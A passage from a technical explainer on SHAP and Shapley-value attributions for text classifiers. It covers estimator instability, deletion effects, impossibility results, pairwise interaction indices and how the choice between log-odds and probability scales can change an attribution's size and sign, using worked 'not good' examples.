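Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this error by explaining one prediction from census data 250 times. Nearly all of it was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. They also built a provably unbiased version of the estimator. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The original KernelSHAP varied less, so they recommend it, together with a method for calculating its uncertainty.

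The error can be large on text. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 sampled coalitions for each restaurant review and still found an average correlation of only 0.37 between the token rankings from different random seeds. With 200 samples, two runs on the same review shared about one of their five highest-ranked tokens. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the correlation was 0.24 with 200 samples, 0.52 with 2,000 and 0.76 with 8,000. Longer texts gave less stable rankings, and stability had already fallen considerably at 20 tokens.

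Attributions can be unstable even when the average difference between runs is small. With 25 samples per review, the mean squared difference rounded to zero, yet the rankings from different runs had a correlation of only 0.04. Sampling whole arrival orders gave more stable rankings, with a correlation of 0.84 at 25 orders per review, but took about three minutes per review. Yang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the attributions directly in under 50 milliseconds. Its attributions are the same every time but can still be wrong. On the restaurant reviews, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.61 with the reference attributions.

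None of this variation is statistical uncertainty in the usual sense. Running the classifier on all $2^n$ masked texts would remove it completely, but we would still not know how a word affects predictions for other reviews or in a classifier trained on different reviews.

For the same reason, the standard errors and p-values from ordinary regression software would be misleading here. They are calculated as if the residuals were random draws from a wider population. In "not good", the residuals of 1.5 are the effect of negation and would be the same in every repetition.

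### Newer estimators

Much of the recent work on estimation deals with interactions, which make the sampled regression inaccurate. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interaction terms to the regression, then divides each one equally among its features. For "not good", this regression would fit all four texts perfectly. In the paper's experiments, adding interaction terms made the estimates more accurate for the same number of model runs. But the number of terms rises quickly with the length of the input, and the regression needs more sampled coalitions than it has terms.

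Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling, in which every sampled coalition is paired with its complement, which keeps exactly the tokens that the coalition masks. This greatly improved accuracy, but nobody had a general explanation until Fumagalli and colleagues proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns exactly the same estimates as a regression with all pairwise interactions, without fitting those interactions.

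Two estimators from 2025, RegressionMSR and ProxySPEX, fit decision trees to the sampled outputs instead of a linear formula. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP when the budget is below five model runs per feature, and about equally accurate with larger budgets. The method that Liu, Parilina and Zhao published in November 2026 uses Owen's diagonal. It estimates the derivative at 11 or 21 points, using about five sampled coalitions per feature in total, and averages the results. They found it competitive with existing methods on three datasets, one of which had 121 features.

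### What SHAP's text explainer returns

When given a text classifier and its tokenizer, the SHAP library defaults to PartitionSHAP rather than KernelSHAP. PartitionSHAP arranges the tokens in a hierarchy of spans and computes Owen values, which generally differ from Shapley values. An Owen value averages a token's contributions only over arrival orders that keep each span together. Owen values and a formula for the Shapley value both come from Guillermo Owen, and Liu, Parilina and Zhao warn against confusing the two.

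The choice of spans affects the result. If "very good" forms a span in "not very good", the words "very" and "good" must be added consecutively, which leaves four of the six orders. The Owen values are −2.75 for "not", +0.125 for "very" and +0.625 for "good". If "not very" forms the span instead, they are −2.375, +0.125 and +0.25. Both sets add up to −2, but the attribution of "good" falls by more than half for the same text and classifier. In an additive model, the choice of spans would not change the values.

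A displayed number may also apply to many tokens. The documentation page for SHAP's *text plot* explains a neural sentiment classifier's outputs, in log-odds, on IMDB reviews. In one review, the word "But" gets +2.49, while −0.627 covers 15 tokens beginning with "Sure, its flawed". Elsewhere on the page, 82 tokens share +1.306 and 157 tokens share −0.086.

These groups arise because the explainer often runs the classifier fewer times than the text has tokens, so it never splits some spans. The plot also merges small groups of tokens that interact strongly. It prints each merged group's token count next to its value, which makes the groups easy to spot in a single review. They are harder to spot in a summary of many reviews, because there SHAP divides a large group's value equally among its tokens. Each of the 157 tokens would get about −0.0005, even though the explainer never tested any of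 them separately.

### Models whose outputs vary

The discussion so far assumes that the same masked text always gives the same output. When a language model generates text, its output is usually partly random, so the value function can return different values for the same coalition. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this affects Shapley values.

The main loss is the guarantee that attributions add up. In the Shapley formula, each intermediate coalition appears with a plus sign, as the result of adding a token, and with a minus sign, as the starting point for adding another. These terms normally cancel when the attributions are summed over all tokens. If the model generates a new answer each time, the values for the same coalition can differ, and the difference stays in the total. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the error but does not restore the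 guarantee.

Storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it makes the attributions add up exactly again for that set of answers, and also saves model runs. But Naudot and colleagues caution that users may then think the model is less random than it is, since another set of stored answers could give different attributions.

They tested these options by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The symptoms were the players, and the payoff was the similarity between the model's answer to a partial list and its answer to the full one. Attributions from stored answers stayed close to those from fresh answers as the number of symptoms varied, while deletion effects fluctuated much more. The test was small and used a single model, and the attributions used as the standard of comparison were themselves random.

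For such a model, the regression's residuals contain random noise as well as interactions. Repeating the calculation with new answers from the model would show how much of a slope's variation comes from the model's randomness, but only for that one prompt.

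## What sign and size say about changing the text

Removing a word with a positive attribution can raise the output, though readers often conclude that it would lower it. In "not good", for example, "good" has an attribution of +0.5, but deleting it raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5.

People draw such conclusions in practice. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists, many of whom misunderstood what SHAP values represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) describe researchers who calculated Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

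### The deletion effect

The deletion effect of a token is the output on the full text minus the output with only that token absent:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For "good" it is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, and for "not" it is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5.

The deletion effect is a token's marginal contribution when that token is added last. In a text of $n$ tokens, this happens in $1/n$ of the orders, so the deletion effect gets half of the weight in the Shapley average for a two-token text but only 5% for a 20-token text. The other 95% goes to contributions measured with at least one other token missing. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that the effect of changing any single input is just one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages.

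In an additive model all of a token's contributions are equal, so the attribution is the deletion effect. Once tokens can interact, the attribution no longer determines the deletion effect at all. To see why, take any text with at least two tokens, $i$ and $j$, and change the classifier so that its output rises by $c$ whenever exactly one of the two is present:

$$w(S) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } S \text{ contains exactly one of } i \text{ and } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

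The Shapley values of $w$ are all zero. Tokens other than $i$ and $j$ never affect $w$, so the dummy property gives them zero. Tokens $i$ and $j$ get equal values by symmetry, and these sum to zero because $w$ is 0 on both the empty text and the full text. By linearity, adding $w$ to the classifier leaves every attribution unchanged. The base value and the output on the full text also stay the same. But the output without token $i$ rises by $c$, so the deletion effect of $i$ falls by $c$, which can be any number.

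In an example of this construction for the phrase "not good", the starting additive classifier gives −2 for "not" and 0.5 for "good", and $c$ is 1.5.

| | Additive classifier | Classifier with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "not" alone | −2 | −0.5 |
| Score of "good" alone | 0.5 | 2 |
| Score of "not good" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Attribution of "good" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Deletion effect of "good" | +0.5 | −1 |

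Even a word with zero attribution can change the classifier's output when deleted, as "very" in "not very good" illustrates. Conversely, redundant words can have positive attributions although deleting just one of them changes nothing, as with the two values in "1 OR 1".

If the output is a probability, a large enough attribution does determine the sign of the deletion effect. No marginal contribution can exceed 1, so the deletion effect must be positive if the attribution is greater than $(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. That threshold is 0.5 for two tokens but 0.95 for 20, which leaves almost nothing for the other 19 tokens to contribute in total. In most texts of ordinary length, no token will come close to the threshold.

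### From the classifier's behaviour to the attribution

In July 2026 Chen and Guo proved several general relationships between behaviour and attribution for Shapley values with a fixed baseline, where each absent word or phrase has one neutral replacement.

If the model's output is at least as high with a word as with its replacement in every context, the word's attribution cannot be negative, because it is an average of marginal contributions that are all zero or more.

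If one word scores at least as high as another whatever the rest of the sentence is, its attribution is also at least as large. For example, if "strong" never scores lower than "stable", the difference between their attributions is an average of score differences that are all zero or more.

Chen and Guo illustrate both results with the two FinBERT sentences described earlier. The sentence reporting "strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94, and "strong" has an attribution of 0.95. Replacing "strong" with "stable" lowers the score to 0.87, and "stable" has an attribution of 0.57. The attribution of "earnings" rises to 0.34, which makes up most of the difference.

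The order of "strong" and "stable" agrees with the theorem, but the sizes of their attributions would mislead anyone editing the sentence. Replacing "strong" with "stable" lowers the attribution by 0.38 but the score by only 0.07. The attribution falls further because it also counts versions of the sentence in which "earnings", "for this quarter" or both have their neutral replacements. In those versions, "strong" must score about 0.5 higher than "stable" on average.

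Two further theorems concern comparisons:

- Within one model, suppose that keeping word A and replacing word B always gives at least as high an output as keeping B and replacing A. The attribution of A is then at least as large as that of B.
- Across two models, suppose that a word raises the output of one model by at least as much as it raises the other's, in every context. Its attribution is then at least as large in the first model.

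The theorems do not extend to different words in different models. Chen and Guo argue, for example, that one cannot compare the importance of "gross margin" for Amazon with that of "earnings" for Tesla. The condition they consider compares what each word adds while the other is absent, but the attributions also depend on what each adds when the other is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "gross margin" adds 0.4 to Amazon's score when "earnings" is absent and nothing when it is present, while "earnings" adds 0.3 to Tesla's score when "gross margin" is absent and 0.5 when it is present. The attributions are then 0.2 for "gross margin" and 0.4 for "earnings", the reverse of the order for the words alone. If "gross margin" added at least as much as "earnings" in both situations, its attribution would have to be at least as large, but few pairs of models are likely to meet this stricter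 condition.

### Reasoning in the other direction

All these theorems show what a classifier's behaviour implies about the attribution. They do not work in reverse, so readers of a SHAP plot cannot use them to infer the behaviour from the attribution. For example, "good" has a positive attribution in "not good", but it does not raise the score in every context.

A positive attribution does imply that the word raises the output in at least one context, because the attribution is an average of the word's effects across contexts, and an average cannot be positive if every effect is zero or negative. For "good", that context is the text with "not" removed. The attribution does not show which context it is, and it may not be the text the reader cares about.

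Chen and Guo sometimes reason in reverse themselves. In a sentence about Tesla, FinBERT's attributions are 0.12 for "gross margin" and 0.04 for "earnings". They conclude from their theorem that gross margin matters more for Tesla, and explain this by the company's rapid growth. But they do not report the outputs that would show whether the theorem's condition holds. They also compare two sentences that differ only in the company. "Earnings" gets 0.61 in the Coca-Cola sentence and 0.36 in the Amazon sentence, and they again cite a theorem without checking its condition. For "strong", they rely on the word's usual meaning in finance.

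Checking the condition would require no extra classifier runs in these examples, because the proofs need it only for the contexts that enter the Shapley value, and an exact calculation already runs the classifier on all of them. The word "strong" has four such contexts. If it raises the output in all four, its deletion effect is also positive, since the full sentence is one of them. Publishing the smallest and largest marginal contribution next to each attribution would show whether the sign holds in every context.

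Chen and Guo tested the effect of removal directly in a larger experiment. They had GPT-5.2 rate the risks described in annual reports from Silicon Valley Bank, Wells Fargo and Crocs, and calculated an attribution for each section of the risk disclosure. Removing the sections with the largest attributions changed the rating much more than removing those with the smallest. This is evidence that size can be a useful guide to what matters. However, the experiment covered only three companies, with six or seven sections each, and sections that each describe further risks are unlikely to reverse one another the way "not" reverses "good".

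They also write that a negative attribution for a risk section would be unreasonable, because describing a risk should never lower the rating. But if adding a section did lower GPT-5.2's rating, a negative attribution might accurately describe the model's faulty behavior.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues ask how much anyone could learn from attributions about the effect of changing a feature, even with the best possible rule for interpreting them. Their answer covers every attribution method that meets two conditions. First, the attributions must sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline (the efficiency property). Second, in an additive model, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's own term. SHAP with interventional averages meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slopes along a path from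 the baseline to the input.

The theorem makes three assumptions about the features and the model:

- The feature is continuous and can move by some distance $\delta$ in either direction from its current value.
- The baseline sometimes gives the feature a value further away than $\delta$.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which allows any behaviour of interest within $\delta$ of the current value to be combined with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class.

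Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases near its current value. The user sees only the attributions and applies some decision rule to them, which may involve chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly answers "rises", in the worst case over all models in the class that rise. Sensitivity is the same worst-case probability for models that fall. The theorem states that for every rule

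$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the attributions already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as "changes the output" and "has no effect".

This is a worst-case result. Someone who knows only that the model belongs to a rich class has no guarantee that attributions will do better than a coin toss. They could still do better for some models, including a typical one.

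The proof constructs two models that give a feature the same attribution but behave differently near its current value. Both models are additive, so the attribution depends on the average of the feature's own function over the baseline. Altering the function far from the current value changes this average without affecting the behaviour nearby, so the attribution can take any value.

For example, suppose the feature is the number of times "good" occurs in a review, and the baseline reviews are evenly split among zero, one, two and three occurrences.

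| Occurrences of "good" | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution for a review with one "good" | +1 | +1 |

Adding a second "good" to the review raises the output of model A by 1 and lowers that of model B by 1. A rule based only on the attribution, which is +1 in both models, must predict a rise with the same probability $q$ for each. It is then right about A with probability $q$ and about B with probability $1-q$, so its average accuracy across the two models is always 1/2.

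### How often the sign is wrong

To go beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how often the sign misleads in a very simple class of models with one input:

$$f(x) = ax^k - x$$

Here $k$ is a fixed whole number of at least 2, and $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines where the average of $x^k$ lies between 1/2 and 1, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope there between 25% and 50% of the time.

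The slope at 1 is $ka - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is above $1/k$. If the baseline has mean 0, the attribution is $a(1 - E[x^k]) - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ is above $1/(1 - E[x^k])$. That threshold is greater than 2, while $1/k$ is at most 1/2. So for any $a$ between 1/2 and 2, the output is rising even though the attribution is negative, and $a$ falls in that range about 29% of the time.

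The proof assumes that the baseline has mean 0, but the formal statement omits this condition, and the result can fail without it. For example, if $k = 2$ and the baseline is always 0.9, the average of $x^2$ is 0.81, which meets the stated condition, but the signs disagree only about 1% of the time. The 25% to 50% range therefore describes one family of models with suitable baselines and is not a general error rate for SHAP.

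Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and picked 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

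SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

These results suggest that the theorem's negative conclusion extends to ordinary trained networks, at least for small changes to a feature. But none of the datasets contained text, and deleting a word is not a small change. The contributions that SHAP averages include the effect of deleting the word, but generally not the effect of moving a feature by a tenth of its range. SHAP might therefore predict deletions better than it predicted the changes in these experiments.

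### Masked tokens and replacement words

As stated, the theorem does not apply to a token that can only be present or masked. A presence indicator has only two values, so there are no distant values at which its function could be changed. The proof also uses additive models, and in an additive model of word presence, the attribution always has the same sign as the deletion effect.

Interactions between words lead to a similar conclusion. The two classifiers for "not good" have identical attributions for both words, but "good" has a positive deletion effect in one and a negative effect in the other. A rule that uses only the attributions cannot distinguish the two classifiers, so its worst-case performance is again no better than guessing if both are among the possible classifiers. Like words, the trial criteria in Bilodeau and colleagues' example are either kept or removed, so the argument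 from interactions probably fits them better than the theorem does.

The theorem is more relevant when other words can replace a token. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that their proofs would extend to discrete features with more than a few values, and a position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words. But words have no natural order, so a reader can't meaningfully ask whether "increasing" a word raises the output, only whether a specific replacement does, such as "decent" for "good".

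If the baseline consists of sampled words, the attribution of "good" compares it with an average over many replacements. The output with "decent" could be almost anything without changing the attribution, as long as the outputs with other words offset it. If the baseline is a mask symbol, the SHAP calculation never runs the classifier on a text containing "decent", so the attribution gives no information about that replacement, even if the model has no interactions.

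### Running the classifier on the changed text

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the changed inputs. For continuous features this can take many runs, because there are infinitely many possible changes. They prove that random trials will eventually detect any effect of a given size if there is a limit on how quickly the model's output can change with its input. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Detecting such an effect with 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs.

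Measuring deletion effects takes far less computation than estimating SHAP values. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same text, running it once on the full text and once without a word gives the exact effect of deleting that word. Doing this for every word in a 200-word review takes 201 runs, while Yang and colleagues still found unstable KernelSHAP rankings with 2,000 sampled coalitions per review. Testing a replacement, such as "decent" for "good", also takes only one extra run.

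Deletion effects cannot replace attributions for every purpose. They do not add up to the difference between the score and the base value. In "not good" they sum to −4.5, but that difference is −1.5. They are also zero for redundant words. Dividing the output among the words therefore still requires a rule such as the Shapley value, though the effect of an edit can be measured directly by making it.

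### Interactions between pairs of words

It is also possible to keep the Shapley framework and report interactions separately. For two tokens $i$ and $j$ in the presence of a coalition $T$, the interaction is

$$v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

When $T$ is empty, this is the pair's joint term, which is −3 for "not" and "good". In longer texts the interaction can depend on $T$, so an interaction index averages it over coalitions, as the Shapley value averages marginal contributions.

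Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present *shapiq*, a software package that calculates several such indices. They describe positive interactions as synergy and negative ones as redundancy, but these labels can mislead when applied to text. The interaction in "not good" is negative because "not" reverses the effect of "good", though neither word is redundant. Two overlapping words of criticism are redundant, yet their interaction on a positivity score is positive, because together they lower the score by less than the sum of their separate effects.

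When pairs of tokens also receive attributions, the usual Shapley properties no longer determine a single rule for assigning them. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) resolves this by extending the regression on masked texts. It keeps the Shapley kernel and adds a term for every pair of tokens, or for larger groups if desired. An earlier index, Shapley Taylor, instead gives each single word the effect of adding it to the empty text and assigns everything else to the pairs.

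The table applies these methods to "not very good", using the same invented scores. The predicted deletion effect of "good" is the sum of all the terms that contain the word.

| Term | Shapley values | Faith-Shap with pairs | Shapley Taylor with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| "very" | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| "good" | +0.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| "not" and "very" | | −0.75 | −0.5 |
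| "not" and "good" | | −3.75 | −3.5 |
| "very" and "good" | | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Sum of all terms | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Predicted deletion effect of "good" | +0.5 | −1.25 | −1 |

The actual deletion effect is −1.5, so both methods that include word pairs get the sign right. They also show that "good" is favourable on its own and that "not" more than cancels it. The remaining error comes from the interaction among all three words. An explanation that included this interaction would match the model's output on every masked text exactly, but it would need seven numbers for three words.

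Tsai and colleagues found similar patterns in a real classifier. They trained BERT to predict whether a film review is positive from its first two sentences. In a review beginning "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative value, but their interaction was +0.818. In another review, "only" and "good" were each positive, and their interaction was −0.375. They chose these examples for interest, so the examples do not show how common such interactions are.

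For 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap needed about 890 runs of the classifier to estimate the pair terms to a set accuracy, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley Taylor and 4,000 for an older index, the Shapley interaction index. For very short texts, an exact calculation is feasible. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the shapiq package's documentation, estimates the attributions for "I really loved this amazing film" from 50 runs. The sentence has only 64 masked versions, so 14 more runs would give the exact attributions, every pairwise interaction and every deletion effect.

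The sign of an interaction can still depend on the choice of index. Tsai and colleagues give an example with 11 people working on a task. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, each pair reduces it by 0.1 through friction, and one person working alone achieves nothing. The interaction between two people is −0.091 under Faith-Shap, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and +0.1 under Shapley Taylor. Only Faith-Shap comes close to the friction of −0.1. Shapley Taylor gives a positive value because it takes each person's individual effect from working alone, where it is zero.

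## How the output scale changes size and sign

The size and sign of an attribution also depend on the scale of the output. A user can have SHAP explain the same prediction as a probability or as log-odds, and the two explanations may differ on which word matters most, or even on whether a word raises or lowers the output.

For a classifier with two classes, each log-odds value $z$ corresponds to exactly one probability:

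$$p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This function, the sigmoid, always rises, so anything that increases the log-odds also increases the probability. But the curve is steep near a probability of 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1. An increase of 2 in the log-odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and a second increase of 2 raises it only to 0.98.

### How the curve creates interactions

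Suppose a logistic regression starts from log-odds of 0 and a text contains two words, each with a coefficient of 2. The model is additive in log-odds, so with an empty baseline each word gets an attribution of exactly 2. In probability, the first word added raises the output by 0.38 and the second raises it by 0.10. SHAP averages over both orders, so each word gets (0.38 + 0.10)/2 = 0.24, although adding either word never raises the probability by that amount.

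The joint term of the two words is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. In the regression, neither word's effect depends on the other, so this interaction comes entirely from the logistic curve. The curve also makes a word's attribution depend on how much else the text contains. If ten such words appeared together, each would still get 2 in log-odds but only 0.05 in probability, because the ten probability attributions must add up to the distance from 0.5 to almost 1.

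The curve can also change the ranking of features. SHAP's *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses an invented model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0 and adds 100 if feature B is above 1.5, which rarely happens. For an input where both features are 0, A gets −0.506 and B gets −6 in log-odds. In probability, A gets −0.113 and B only −0.027, because even an increase of 100 in the log-odds cannot raise a probability above 1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also found that the order of important features differed between the two scales for a model trained on real data.

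The scales are easy to mix up. The weights in *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) are contributions to the log-odds, because they sit inside a sigmoid, but the paper describes them as contributions to the probability of the disease. A weight of 2 can add at most 0.46 to the probability, and only when it moves the log-odds from −1 to 1.

### When the sign changes

Now suppose two words, *a* and *b*, do interact in a classifier. For example, *a* might be "decent", which is mild praise by itself but weakens the effect of *b*, "superb". The log-odds below are invented. The last column shows whether a system that requires a probability of at least 0.9 accepts the text (1) or rejects it (0).

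| Words present | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| *a* | 1 | 0.731 | 0 |
| *b* | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |
| *a* and *b* | 3.5 | 0.971 | 1 |
| Attribution of *a* | (1 − 1.5)/2 = −0.25 | (0.231 − 0.023)/2 = +0.10 | 0 |
| Attribution of *b* | (5 + 2.5)/2 = +3.75 | (0.493 + 0.240)/2 = +0.37 | 1 |

On both the log-odds and the probability scale, word *a* raises the output when it is added first and lowers it when it is added second. In log-odds, the decrease of 1.5 is larger than the increase of 1. In probability, the increase is larger, because the decrease happens where the curve is almost flat and is only 0.023.

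In this example, the negative sign from log-odds is the better guide to editing the text, since deleting *a* raises the probability from 0.971 to 0.993. But log-odds do not always give the better sign. Suppose the log-odds are 5 with neither word, 3.5 with *a*, 0 with *b* and 1 with both. Word *a* again gets −0.25 in log-odds and +0.10 in probability, but deleting it from the text with both words lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50.

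With a fixed baseline, such as a mask symbol, the sign can flip only if the word raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others. A word that never lowers the log-odds never lowers the probability either, so by Chen and Guo's theorem its attribution can't be negative on either scale. In a logistic regression on word presence with an empty baseline, the signs on the two scales therefore always agree.

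### Sign changes without interactions in log-odds

This guarantee fails when the baseline is an average over many texts, because the average probability does not correspond to the average log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example. If the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance, their average is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

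Suppose a classifier has a single feature, and its outputs for the baseline texts average 2 in log-odds and 0.74 in probability. If the text to explain has log-odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82, the feature's attribution is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 in log-odds and 0.82 − 0.74 = +0.08 in probability. The sign differs between the two scales even though a classifier with one feature has no interactions.

SHAP offers a third calculation, which averages probabilities and converts the averages to log-odds before computing the attributions. The feature then gets 1.5 − 1.05 = +0.45. So "the attribution in log-odds" could mean +0.45 if the averaging came before the conversion, or −0.5 if it came after. Sudjianto and Burakov average probabilities to measure how informative a feature is about the risk of default in a population. Recovering the coefficients of a logistic regression requires averaging log-odds.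 With a single fixed baseline text there is nothing to average, so the two log-odds calculations agree.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, simulated a million cases from a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. When the features' contributions to the log-odds had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the log-odds and probability attributions had different signs in 6% of cases if the average log-odds were 0, and in 11% if they were 1. The most important feature differed between the two scales in 4% and 6% of cases, respectively. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, there was almost no disagreement, because the curve relating log-odds to probability is nearly straight over such a short range. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, signs differed in about 21% of cases.

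These rates depend on the simulated distributions, so they are weak evidence of how often the signs would differ for a text classifier, but the mechanism is more general. When the average log-odds are above 0, uncertainty about a feature lowers the average probability, because the curve flattens towards the top and an increase in log-odds changes the probability less than an equal decrease. Learning the feature's value removes that uncertainty, so a feature exactly at its average gets an attribution of zero in log-odds but a positive one in probability.

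### Two explanations of one film review

The notebook *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* in SHAP's documentation explains the same reviews on both scales. Its classifier is a version of DistilBERT, a small neural language model. The first review compares a science-fiction series unfavourably with *Star Trek*, but the classifier gives the review a 0.924 probability of being positive.

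| | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.437 | −0.253 |
| Output | 0.924 | 2.501 |
| Difference to explain | 0.487 | 2.753 |
| Attribution of "good" | 0.268 | 1.422 |
| Share of the difference | 55% | 52% |

The word "good" occurs twice in the review, and the table shows the second occurrence. The first is in the phrase "it is to good", which gets 1.448 in log-odds, slightly more than the second "good". In probability, the phrase's tokens total only 0.102, less than half as much as the second "good". The word therefore looks clearly more important than the phrase in the probability plot, but only about as important in the log-odds plot.

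In the second review, "Worth" has an attribution of 0.164 in probability, larger in magnitude than the −0.114 for "but". In log-odds, "but" has the larger magnitude, at −1.739 compared with +1.247 for "Worth".

A few tokens also have different signs on the two scales. In the first review, one occurrence of "is" gets −0.028 in probability and +0.078 in log-odds, and "think" gets +0.006 in probability and −0.09 in log-odds. These are weak evidence of real sign changes because the values are small and the explainer approximates them after splitting the text differently on each scale.

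The notebook switches to log-odds because probabilities "are not additive" and, it says, the conversion makes the values sum to the output correctly. This is a mistake, since efficiency holds for every value function and the attributions therefore sum correctly on either scale. The notebook's own probability attributions add up to 0.487, apart from rounding. SHAP's reference page for tree models also describes a probability option whose attributions sum to the probability.

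Many classifiers combine evidence by adding log-odds, and for these the log-odds scale avoids the interactions that the sigmoid creates when it converts log-odds to probabilities. One example is naive Bayes, a simple text classifier that treats words as independent within each class. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that with two classes and a suitable baseline, a feature's Shapley value differs from its contribution to the log-odds only by an amount that is the same for every input. A neural network also computes its probabilities from raw class scores, but words can interact before that step, so switching to log-odds removes only the interactions due to the sigmoid.

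### Why a log-odds attribution needs a starting point

SHAP's reference page notes that the sigmoid conversion from log-odds to probability has to be applied to the sum of the base value and all the attributions. Applying it to a single word's attribution of 1.422 gives 0.81, which is the probability of a text whose total log-odds are 1.422, not the word's effect on the probability.

Converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability requires a starting probability. An increase of 1.422 from the base value of −0.253 would raise the probability from 0.44 to 0.76, or by 33 percentage points. If the same increase ended at the review's actual output, it would raise the probability from 0.75 to 0.92, or by 18 points. Neither change is the deletion effect of "good". The probability attribution, 27 points, is an average over many starting points, so it does not describe a change from any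 one of them.

One simple way to avoid the choice is to multiply every log-odds attribution by the same factor, so that the total equals the change in probability. The plot is then in familiar units, but the numbers are generally not the Shapley values of the probability. In the example with *a* and *b*, the factor is 0.471/3.5 = 0.134, so *a* would get −0.03 instead of +0.10.

### Odds ratios, percentage points and decisions

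The odds of an outcome are $p/(1-p)$, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In a logistic regression, adding a word with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, the word's odds ratio, regardless of the other words in the text. A coefficient of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4. Sudjianto and Burakov use the example of a probability of default rising from 10% to 20%. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the log-odds rise by 0.81. The same factor would raise a probability of 50% to 69%, and a probability of 98% to 99.1%.

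A log-odds attribution can therefore be read as a factor on the odds. For the film review, the odds of a positive rating rise from 0.78 at the baseline to 12.2 for the full text, a factor of 15.7. The attribution of "good" accounts for a factor of $e^{1.422} = 4.1$, and the factors of all the tokens multiply to 15.7. For a neural classifier, 4.1 is a geometric mean of the factors by which "good" multiplies the odds in different contexts. It is an odds ratio in the regression sense only if the factor is the same in every context.

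Probability attributions let a reader say, for example, that "good" accounts for 27 of the 49 percentage points between the baseline and the review. SHAP's documentation describes the choice between log-odds and probability as one between evidence and percentages. Going from 98% to 99.99% adds 5.3 to the log-odds but only 2 points to the probability, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds and 10 points to the probability. Someone who screens for very rare errors may care about the first change, but most readers of a sentiment score would notice only the second.

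Any probability threshold has an equivalent in log-odds, so a text that passes on one scale also passes on the other, but the word credited for the pass may differ. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining whichever output people will use, so a bank that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision itself. In the example above, this gives all the credit to *b*. The drawback is that such attributions jump at the threshold. If the output with both words fell from 0.971 to 0.899, the decision would become 0, and the attributions would change from 0 to −0.5 for *a* and from 1 to +0.5 for *b*.

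### Can people read log-odds?

The strongest argument against log-odds is that people find them hard to use. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks are 0.10 and 0.25. Both learn that a feature has a coefficient of 1.61, so one more unit multiplies their odds by 5. This raises Alice's risk to 0.36 and Bob's to 0.63. If a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high, only Bob moves into the high-risk group.

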